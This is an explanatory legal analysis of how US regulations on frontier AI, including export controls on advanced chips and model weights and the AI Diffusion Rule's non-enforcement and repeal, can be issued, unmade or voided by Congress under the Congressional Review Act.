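In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court required judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was permissible. An agency could later switch to another permissible reading if it justified the change, so courts could uphold opposite readings from two administrations. The Court left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under the old approach.

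*Loper Bright* should make disputed interpretations of a statute last longer once a court has ruled on them. Suppose a court held that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports from AI developers. A later president could stop demanding them, but could no longer expect judges to accept that the Act doesn't grant this power. If the court held the opposite, no later president could restore the reporting requirement without Congress. Officials can still change policy where a statute clearly leaves the choice to them.

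The decision may also make some repeals easier. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully, because the judges agreed that the law left the agency no choice. Agencies may not lose more often overall, since *Deference Realities* (2026) found no consistent link between how much deference courts were supposed to give agencies and how often the agencies won.

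### Powers exempt from the usual procedure

The two statutes most important to existing federal power over frontier AI both depart from these rules. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the government's functions under that Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*. Those sections include the duty to take comments (section 553) and the "arbitrary and capricious" test (section 706). The exemption's two exceptions concern penalties. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations.

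The Commerce Department can therefore repeal an export rule without taking comments, and opponents cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge its reasons. They could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute, but those cases are harder to win. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called a similar exemption in the previous export statute unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. Congress included the current exemption when it replaced that statute in 2018.

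The Defense Production Act has a narrower exemption. Its section 709 exempts regulations from sections 551 to 559 but does not mention the judicial review provisions in sections 701 to 706, according to the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking*. Judges can therefore probably still review whether a repeal under this Act was arbitrary. Another section protects companies from liability for obeying a regulation that later proves invalid, which suggests that Congress expected courts to strike some down. The Act's own comment procedure requires the agency to publish written responses to comments with the final rule. Officials can waive advance comment only for temporary rules in urgent circumstances.

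| Requirement for a repeal | Ordinary regulation | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Yes, with exceptions such as good cause | At least 30 days, with a waiver for urgent temporary rules | No |
| Response to comments | To significant ones | Yes, in writing | No |
| Court review for arbitrariness | Yes | Probably | No, except over penalties |
| Advance notice to congressional committees | Not under the general procedure | Not under section 709 | Yes |

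Other rules may escape notice and comment because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts those involving a "foreign affairs function". In March 2025 the State Department declared that the term covered a wide range of cross-border activity. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that courts would decide how far the exemption reaches (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025). The declaration changed little for the Commerce Department's export controls, because their own statute already exempted them.

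### Are rules made without procedure easy to unmake?

Rules that officials can make without procedure may be just as quick to unmake. In 2025 the government changed its position twice in about five months on emissions standards for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. In July the Environmental Protection Agency delayed the standards through an interim rule, saying that companies could not comply in time. By the autumn it had decided that they could, and withdrew the delay. In November Trump exempted the ovens for two years under a separate power in the Clean Air Act, saying that the technology for meeting the standards was unproven.

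An agency may struggle to repeal even a policy that was easy to make. The Obama administration created the immigration programme at issue in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* by memorandum in 2012, without public comment (Wolfman, 2021). When the Trump administration tried to end it, also by memorandum, hundreds of thousands of people depended on it and courts could review the decision. Nearly three years later, the Supreme Court told the administration to reconsider.

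How easily officials can repeal a rule therefore depends heavily on whether a court can review their reasons. A Defense Production Act rule would have some of the protection that saved the immigration programme, if someone had the right to sue. An export rule has almost none, because challengers cannot bring the same kind of claim.

Even an unprotected rule can last if officials have no reason to remove it. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a 2020 count in which agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s. Many such rules stay in force because an interim rule remains law until the agency acts again. The Commerce Department's October 2022 controls on advanced chips began as an interim rule under the exempt export statute. Officials have amended them repeatedly, but the basic controls remained after the change of president in 2025. The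 department was also free to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule without taking comments, yet left the text in place long after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

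## Non-enforcement and formal repeal: the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The rule was law for 675 days, longer than Executive Order 14110 lasted, but the government never enforced it.

### What the rule required

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology. By 2024 the Commerce Department required one for advanced AI chips going to China and several dozen other countries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world but eased it for favoured destinations. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to keep adversaries from obtaining what they need to train advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centres in the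 United States and allied countries.

The rule divided the world into three groups:

- Fewer than twenty close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes their treatment as "much more favorable".
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained largely shut out, as did Macau.
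- About 120 other countries, from Poland to Brazil, could obtain licences up to a national limit.

The bureau set that limit in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. Each country in the third group could receive up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards the limit. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres abroad. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a separate "national" authorisation for other operators. A company with the universal authorisation could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country in the third group.

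The rule also contained the first export control on AI models themselves. Under a new classification, 4E091, developers needed a licence to send the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) to any country, with exceptions for companies from close partner countries. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used in Order 14110. Using a model over the internet does not transfer its weights, so the control mainly affected developers that wanted to run their models on servers abroad.

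### From issue to repeal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes legal effect |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce publishes it in the Federal Register |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump takes office |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | Compliance falls due for most provisions |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance falls due for the remaining provisions |
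| 26 February 2026 | Commerce sends a repeal rule for White House review |
| March 2026 | Commerce withdraws the repeal rule |
| 31 May 2026 | Commerce says that an older licence requirement still applies |
| 19 November 2026 | Commerce formally repeals most of the rule |

The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to prepare, which left the new administration almost four months to decide what to do. Commerce announced its decision two days before the deadline. It said it would publish a notice of repeal, tell its enforcement officers to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

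The export statute did not require Commerce to take comments, so procedure does not explain why the repeal took another eighteen months. A more likely explanation is that officials had not agreed on a replacement. They also could not simply delete the rule, because its drafters had moved parts of older controls on China into it, and Commerce would have had to restore those parts at the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the repeal as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is unusual for a Commerce regulation, and suggests that the bureau was not making the main decisions.

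Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it could have suspended the rule through a notice in the Federal Register, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. That rule, published in September 2025, extended export restrictions from listed foreign companies to firms they own. That November, Commerce suspended it for a year without taking comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without taking comments. Exporters affected by the Affiliates Rule could therefore point to a published regulation that lifted their duties until a stated date.

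### What exporters could rely on

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the press release in May 2026 at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes a repeal. Commerce had told GAO that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. So a company that shipped advanced chips to an ordinary buyer in Poland in September 2025 without a licence or an exception was breaking the law, even though the government had promised not to enforce the rule.

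The bureau had created several new exceptions that let companies ship without a licence, and exporters could not be sure these still applied after the promise not to enforce the rule. A decision not to enforce has no obvious effect on a permission, but GAO noted that Commerce wrote about the rule's rights, as well as its obligations, as things of the past.

There was a more serious problem with the older controls on China. Since November 2023, Commerce had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. This prevented a Chinese firm from avoiding the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When Commerce stopped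 enforcing the new requirements in that section, exporters could not tell whether the old one still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the old requirement was still in force, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and non-enforcement covered only what the rule had added. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries for almost a year, though nobody knew how many. The bureau did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. In an alert republished by Mondaq, a law firm blamed "industry-wide confusion" for the risk of accidental violations, and Crowell & Moring advised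 companies to consider whether to report their own past shipments.

If Commerce had resumed enforcement before the repeal, companies would have had no further grace period unless officials granted one, because the compliance dates had passed. A future government must now write a new rule, but it can still do so without taking public comments. Formal repeal is therefore less of an obstacle to reviving an export rule than to reviving most other regulations, although internal disagreement can hold up even a rule exempt from public comment, as it did with the draft that stalled in early 2026.

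### Could a later government punish past shipments?

In theory, a later government could probably bring civil cases over shipments made during the eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to act. Even the earliest shipments, from May 2025, will be within that period when the next president takes office in January 2029. The repeal does not necessarily protect exporters. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute sellers for breaking a wartime price regulation that officials had since revoked, because the statute behind it was still in force.

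Civil liability under the export statute does not depend on intent, and a fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Pillsbury also mentions General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, move or service an item while knowing that someone has exported it unlawfully. A bank or maintenance company that later dealt with the chips could be liable too.

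Exporters would argue that they had relied on what the government told them. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a company accused of polluting a river to argue that official regulations had misled it about what the law required. That precedent would help exporters, particularly in a criminal case, where prosecutors must also show that the exporter acted wilfully. It does not fit exactly, because Commerce said only that it would not enforce the rule, not that unlicensed shipments were lawful. In civil cases, courts seldom hold the government to informal assurances.

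A future administration would have little to gain from punishing a company for selling chips to a friendly country after Commerce had publicly disowned the rule. Sales to Chinese subsidiaries are much riskier, because the bureau's position since May 2026 implies that the licence requirement for them never lapsed. A government could therefore penalise those sales without relying on the AI Diffusion Rule's additions.

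### Challenging a decision not to enforce

People who wanted the rule enforced had little chance of persuading a court to order it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Like a prosecutor, an agency has to weigh its limited resources and its chances of success. When it declines to act, it also usually doesn't restrict anyone's liberty or property, so there is less for a court to protect.

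The Court left room for exceptions. Congress can limit an agency's discretion by specifying in a statute when the agency must act. The justices also declined to decide what should happen if an agency "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its statutory duties. Lower courts have since been more willing to review a general policy than a decision about one offender, because such a policy is more likely to contain a legal interpretation that judges can examine.

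Commerce's announcement looks like a good candidate for such an exception. It covered every company and every provision, and officials justified it by calling the rule bad policy, without mentioning scarce resources. GAO similarly distinguished Commerce's policy from decisions about which cases to pursue first, and concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

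The exception would still have been difficult to use, and there is no sign that anyone tried. Given the export statute's exemption, a challenger would have had to argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. Because the statute says the president "may" impose many of these controls, it would have been hard to show that officials had abandoned a duty. The challenger would also have needed a concrete injury. A data centre company in Japan might have claimed that it lost business when the limits on its competitors in other countries disappeared, but it would have had to prove that customers would otherwise have come to Japan.

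### What the November 2026 rule changed

The repeal was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, which took effect on publication. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that the bureau removed most, but not all, of the old rule.

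| Subject | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips to most countries | Licence required, with exceptions and national limits | Removed; earlier licence requirements for higher-risk countries return |
| Weights of closed frontier models | Licence required under 4E091 | Removed |
| Exceptions for close partners and small orders | Created | Removed |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Created | Kept |
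| Control over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology | Extended to shipments anywhere in the world | Kept |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Same as other countries in the third group | New licence requirement, except for US-based companies |
| Data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | No specific licence requirement | New licence requirement above a threshold |

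The manufacturing exception lets companies send controlled items to chip makers in most countries without a licence. Commerce also kept a more important provision, the Biden administration's extension of the "foreign direct product" rule to shipments between any two foreign countries. The rule lets Commerce control a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do. The Trump administration now relies on the extension for its own controls.

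Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the bureau deleted provisions on model weights, including classification 4E091, the control on weights produced abroad, and the regulations' definition of "model weights".

The new control applies when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100 chips) to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Data centres that share work across a network count together. Operators already supplying that much have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The bureau exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

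This control narrowed a position that the bureau had held for almost eighteen years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and confirmed the advice in 2014. The advice was only an informal opinion, yet it survived under three presidents before Trump's second term. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of past data centre projects "contestable", so companies that built a business on the old advice have some reason to worry about their past conduct.

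Gayed calls the November rule "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy", whereas Morrison Foerster sees it as part of a long expansion of chip controls. Gayed is comparing the rule with the text of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Morrison Foerster with actual practice. Commerce lifted a licence requirement for most of the world, but nobody had been enforcing it, so most companies noticed only the new duties.

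### Chip controls since 2022

The Biden administration's main controls on chips for China lasted much longer. In October 2022 Commerce began requiring a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly altered chips that fell outside the limits. In October 2023 Commerce rewrote the limits to include those chips and extended the licence requirement to cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced related controls of their own in 2023.

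Trump kept the basic controls, which had been in force for 27 months when he returned to office, but changed how strictly Commerce applied them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and had them decide case by case instead. The licence requirement itself did not change, but its effect on Chinese buyers could change greatly, since the same requirement can be anything from a ban to mostly paperwork, depending on how often officials grant licences.

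The survival of the 2022 controls is therefore better evidence about the legal framework than about how many chips China could buy. A president can loosen an export control without repealing it, as long as the statute leaves licensing decisions to the executive.

### Seventeen years on emergency powers

Export controls have also lasted without a current export statute to authorize them. In August 2001, days before the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and ordered the existing export regulations to continue. In September the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a replacement statute, but the House never passed it. Bush, Obama and Trump renewed the emergency every August until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018.

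Any of these presidents could have ended the emergency with a signature or let it expire, but none did, and exporters of machine tools, encryption software and laboratory equipment went on applying for licences much as before. Courts had already accepted this kind of arrangement. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for selling laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during an earlier gap in the export statute, when President Ford had kept the regulations in force under emergency powers.

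The arrangement weakened enforcement. Until Congress raised the penalties in October 2007, the maximum civil fine under the emergency statute was $50,000 or less, which a large exporter could treat as a business expense. The controls still lasted seventeen years under a formally temporary executive measure before the 2018 Act, which provided higher fines and had no end date.

### Timing, content or agreement?

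Timing hurt the AI Diffusion Rule. When Trump took office, no company had yet rearranged its business around the rule, and opponents then had almost four months to lobby a new government that had no stake in it. By contrast, companies and allied governments had more than two years to adapt to the October 2022 controls before the change of president.

However, Commerce published another chip rule one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, and that one survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories abroad to presume that an advanced chip needed a licence unless they could show otherwise, for example because an approved company had designed it. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from ordering restricted chips through intermediaries. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and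 Security (2026) was still using these presumptions, and in November it made them harder to overcome. The bureau had issued both rules under the same statute, and both were interim final rules. Factories had to comply with the second rule from the end of January 2025, so its opponents had much less time to lobby. That may have helped the rule survive, but it cannot explain why the new administration later made it stricter.

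The two rules differed more in content. The second rule mainly burdened factories that served Chinese designers. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted what American companies could sell to about 120 countries, many of them friendly, and both industry and foreign governments protested. Several Republican senators who supported strict controls on China also asked Commerce to withdraw it. The administration nevertheless required licences for sales to five friendly countries in November 2026. This time it exempted companies based in the United States if the exporter filed reports, so the largest American cloud companies had less reason to object.

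The most convincing explanation is that controls last when successive administrations agree on their purpose. Both Biden and Trump wanted to keep the best chips from China, and their officials took over each other's regulations to do it. They disagreed about whether the United States should ration computing power for the rest of the world. Agreement also helps explain why the emergency controls of 2001 to 2018 lasted despite their weak legal basis, since no president seriously opposed them. But the effect of agreement is hard to separate from the effect of a control's content, because whether the two administrations agreed depended partly on whom the control affected. These are also only a few cases, all from one area of law in which presidents have unusual freedom.

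The control on model weights, classification 4E091, had the least support. Commerce kept none of it, although by the summer of 2026 the administration had become worried about foreign access to frontier models. The classification was still in the Code of Federal Regulations that June, when officials decided to restrict Anthropic's newest models. They sent the company a letter instead of enforcing the rule, and deleted the classification five months later.

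## Disapproval by Congress under the Congressional Review Act

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel an agency's rule by passing a disapproval resolution, a one-sentence law that moves through the Senate faster than most laws. Congress could have voided the AI Diffusion Rule this way in the spring of 2025, whereas the Commerce Department took eighteen months to repeal it. After a disapproval, the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress later authorises it. This restriction also binds later administrations, although they can bring back an order that a president revoked or a regulation that an agency repealed.

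### From submission to signature

Congress used to cancel some executive actions without the president's agreement, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it could not. According to Sam Batkins and Adam White, writing for the Cato Institute (2017), the Congressional Review Act was a response to that ruling, and the Senate passed it 100 to 0.

An agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Carey and Davis (2021), in *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*, describe three clocks that start once Congress has received the rule and the agency has published it:

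- For 60 calendar days, leaving out longer recesses, any member of either house can introduce a resolution against the rule.
- After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution away from a committee that has not acted on it.
- For 60 days on which the Senate meets, a simple majority of senators can bring the resolution to the floor and pass it.

Senators can debate the resolution for at most ten hours and cannot amend it. They also cannot filibuster it, as they can most bills, by prolonging debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The House has no special procedure for the first vote, but its majority can already set the terms of debate. The president then signs or vetoes the resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

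Presidents seldom agree to void their own administration's rules, so the Act is most useful just after the White House changes party. To allow time for a full review, Congress treats a rule as received on the 15th day of its next session if fewer than 60 working days remained in either house's session when the rule arrived. All three clocks then start again, so a new Congress and president can review rules the previous administration finished in its last months.

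The Act covers formal regulations and many guidance documents and policy statements that agencies can issue without taking public comments. It excludes rules that apply to particular parties, rules on an agency's own management, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. It also covers rules under the Export Control Reform Act and the Defense Production Act, because neither statute's exemption from the usual rulemaking procedure mentions the Congressional Review Act. Congress can therefore void an export rule even though judges cannot review the department's reasons for it.

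### Forty-three disapprovals, none on AI

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists every disapproval that has become law. By August 2026 there were 43:

| Period | Disapprovals | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2016 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 and 2018 | 16 | Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump |
| 2026, to August | 1 | Trump |

Trump signed the last of his first term's 16 disapprovals in May 2018, although writers often date all 16 to 2017. In 42 of the 43 cases, the agency had issued the rule under a president of the other party. The exception was a July 2017 arbitration rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which an Obama appointee still led.

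Disapprovals make up a large share of the laws passed by the current Congress because it has passed few others. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* counted 121 laws by October 2026, and GAO lists 23 disapprovals from the same Congress, equal to 19% of that total.

None of the 43 rules was about AI, probably mainly because federal agencies have finished very few binding AI rules. The closest were two rules on digital finance, one on payment apps and the other on reporting sales of digital assets.

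### What "substantially the same" means

The law treats a disapproved rule as though it had never taken effect. The bar on issuing a similar rule has no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is the Effect of Enacting a Congressional Review Act Resolution*. The Labor Department has never reissued the workplace ergonomics rule that Congress voided in 2001. By early 2021, agencies had issued new versions of only two disapproved rules, and in both cases another statute required a rule on the subject.

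Congress did not define "substantially the same". For years it was unclear whether judges could apply the phrase, because the Act bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter". Courts have addressed both questions in a telephone industry lawsuit.

In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a long order on privacy, mainly for broadband providers. One section required companies to report data breaches. Congress disapproved the whole order in April 2017. In 2023 the commission adopted a new order that dealt only with data breaches, and industry groups argued that the disapproval barred it. In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), a Sixth Circuit panel upheld the new order by two votes to one.

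The majority first decided that it could hear the argument. The FCC had issued the new order under its communications statute, not "under" the Congressional Review Act, so the Act's bar on judicial review did not apply. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes the case as the first in which a court decided whether a new rule was substantially the same as a disapproved one.

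The judges then compared the 2016 order as a whole with the new one. Congress had disapproved a broad set of privacy rules, while the new order covered a single subject. The majority reasoned that Congress could have written the Act to bar every part of a disapproved rule if it had wanted to. Under a ban that broad, an agency might be unable to reuse even a harmless definition. The majority added that the two sets of breach requirements were different. The new order excused some accidental disclosures made in good faith, gave companies more freedom over how to notify customers, and covered telephone relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities.

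Judge Griffin, dissenting, relied on the Congressional Review Act's definition of a rule, which is borrowed from the Administrative Procedure Act and covers "the whole or a part" of an agency's statement. In Griffin's view, Congress had therefore disapproved each part of the 2016 order, including the section on data breaches. Griffin considered the changes to that section technical, and warned that an agency could evade a disapproval with small edits. If the bar blocked something essential, Congress could authorise it in a new law.

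Griffin's reading fits the statutory definition well, and it would stop an agency from reissuing a disapproved rule in pieces. But it would also permanently bar provisions that nobody in Congress had objected to. Max Sarinsky points out in *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that agencies under both parties had compared whole rules, as had the only other appeals court to touch on the question. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports the industry, answers that a ban on reissuing a whole rule does not give an agency permission to reissue part of it.

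The panel's decision is no longer law. The industry asked all the Sixth Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. The FCC opposed the request, although Brendan Carr, by then its chairman, had voted against the data breach order in 2023. The commission's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) called the dispute "a matter of degree, not of kind". On 31 July 2026 the court agreed to rehear the case, which under its own rules vacated the panel's decision (Sixth Circuit, *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al*, 2026). The judges heard arguments in October and asked both sides tough questions (Neenan, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

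How judges compare a new rule with a disapproved one will affect how agencies should write AI rules. If judges compare whole rules, an agency that loses a broad rule can later bring back the parts it most needs. If they compare each part, the agency would be wiser to put a reporting duty, a security standard and an export control in three separate rules, so that Congress could not bar all three with one vote.

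### Documents that no agency sent to Congress

*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, by Jack Jones and Ricky Revesz in The Regulatory Review, identifies two important limits on the Act: Congress can disapprove only rules, and members have to introduce a resolution within 60 days of Congress receiving the rule. Congress stretched both limits in 2025.

Congress stretched the time limit by voiding federal land plans that it had never received. The Interior Department writes these long-term plans, which cover matters such as mining, grazing and wildlife. It had never treated them as rules, so it did not send them to Congress. In 2025 members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) about four Biden-era plans, in Montana, North Dakota, Alaska and Wyoming, and GAO concluded that they were rules. By Senate practice, publishing such an opinion in the Congressional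 Record counts as submitting the rule, so the 60-day time limits started only then, and Congress voided all four plans.

Congress had used this method once before, in 2018, against a five-year-old bulletin on car loans. A document that an agency has not submitted to Congress can therefore remain open to disapproval for years. In April 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), Congress voided a Biden-era Interior Department order against mining in a Minnesota national forest. The order was more than three years old.

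Congress also voided actions that GAO did not consider rules. California can set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. The Biden administration granted three such waivers for cars and trucks, and in February 2025 the agency's new leaders sent them to Congress as rules. GAO said the waivers were not rules and would fall under the exception for particular parties even if they were. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed with GAO. According to the American Action Forum, senators used an unrelated resolution on hydrogen vehicles to settle procedural objections, then disregarded the advice. Trump signed the three disapprovals in June 2025.

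California and other states have sued, arguing that Congress unconstitutionally disapproved a state's rules instead of a federal agency's. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that judges can hear constitutional challenges to the Act, but both upheld it. The states' argument is new, and the district court had not ruled on it by February 2026.

Much federal AI policy is in guidance, testing methods and voluntary frameworks. Like the land plans, these are documents that agencies may not think of as rules. GAO has concluded that even non-binding documents can be rules under the Act, so if an agency publishes a framework for early access to models under Executive Order 14409, a future Congress could void it. Congress could not use the Act against the executive order itself, because the president is not an agency. Guidance on how agencies use AI internally might fall under the exception for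 agency management, but a Senate majority can override GAO's view of an exception, as it did with the vehicle waivers.

Disapproval would add little to a new president's power to end such a framework, since officials could withdraw it in a day. It would mainly restrict that president's successor, who could not publish a similar framework without a new law, though companies could still share their models by agreement. An agency can reduce the risk of disapproval by sending its guidance to Congress as soon as it is finished, so that the review periods run out while a friendly president can still veto a resolution. A later Congress can then no longer treat the document as new. If the agency calls its framework informal and does not submit it, the framework stays open to disapproval for longer.

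### When the duty is in the statute

Congress can void a regulation without changing the law that required it. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to collect a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities. The agency's rule of November 2024 set out the procedures, including how companies could combine figures from several facilities and claim exemptions. Congress disapproved the rule in March 2025. The charge remained in the statute, so the agency still had a duty to collect it, but the disapproval removed the procedures for doing so and barred similar ones.

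The legal scholar Coglianese (2023) argues in *Solving the Congressional Review Act's Conundrum* that disapproving a rule does not end an agency's statutory duty to issue one. The fixed wording of a disapproval resolution does not repeal any other statute, and courts are reluctant to find that Congress has repealed a law without saying so. The Congressional Review Act also gives an agency an extra year if it had a legal deadline for the disapproved rule, which would make no sense if disapproval had ended the duty.

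Coglianese therefore proposes comparing only the parts of a rule that the agency was free to choose. Suppose a rule has 100 words and a statute dictates 70 of them. After a disapproval, the agency can keep those 70 but must substantially change the other 30, for example by adding waivers or giving companies longer to comply.

The Securities and Exchange Commission faced this problem with a rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. Congress required the rule in 2010, in some detail, then disapproved the commission's version in 2017. The commission issued a new version in January 2021 and, according to Coglianese, adopted the basic framework of this analysis.

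Batkins and White are more pessimistic, citing a statement by the Act's sponsors that a disapproval "may work to prohibit the reissuance of any rule" where a statute leaves an agency little choice. They would have judges use the debate over each disapproval to decide whether Congress wanted a better rule or no rule. That test would favor a new payments rule, because Republican leaders said they expected the commission to try again. But the sponsors made their statement after Congress had passed the Act, and courts have given it little weight. Coglianese's approach is more convincing because it lets judges apply both statutes.

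Congress instead dealt with the methane problem by delaying the charge until 2034 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. If the charge is still law then, the agency will have to write a new rule that differs from the disapproved one wherever the statute allows a choice.

Congress could delay the methane charge with a simple majority in the Senate because the charge raises revenue, so the delay qualified for the special procedure for budget laws. A duty to report on AI models raises no revenue, so removing it from a statute would normally take 60 Senate votes.

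The Defense Production Act gives much less protection against a disapproval, because it permits a reporting rule for AI developers without requiring one. Under Coglianese's approach, nearly every feature of the old rule would count in the comparison, because the Commerce Department chose nearly all of them. If Congress instead required the department by statute to collect test results from developers above a stated threshold, those features would survive the disapproval of an implementing rule.

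### A reporting rule finished in October 2028

Suppose the Commerce Department revives the reporting duty of Order 14110 as a regulation and publishes the final version on 16 October 2028, three weeks before a presidential election. Suppose also that the Defense Production Act is still in force and that the other party wins the presidency and both houses of Congress. The 2029 review dates below are estimates based on Carey and Davis's dates for 2021, their most recent example of a Congress that began under similar conditions.

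| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2028 | Commerce publishes the rule and sends it to Congress |
| 7 November 2028 | Voters elect a new president and Congress |
| 15 November 2028 | The rule takes effect, after 30 days |
| 3 January 2029 | The new Congress meets |
| Mid-January 2029 | Companies file their first quarterly reports |
| 20 January 2029 | The new president takes office |
| About 2 February 2029 | The 15th working day arrives, and the clocks start again |
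| About 22 February 2029 | Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee |
| Early April 2029 | The period for introducing a resolution ends |
| Early to mid-May 2029 | The Senate's fast procedure ends |
| By June 2029 | The president signs the resolution, if both houses have passed it |

The 30-day wait applies only if the rule is not "major". It probably would not be, because about fifteen companies could file reports for far less than $100 million a year. A major rule could not take effect for at least 60 days, until mid-December, but companies would probably still file their first reports before the new president took office.

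If the president signed the resolution on 30 March, the rule would have been in force for 135 days. The law would then treat the rule as though it had never taken effect, so the government could not penalise a company that had failed to file in January.

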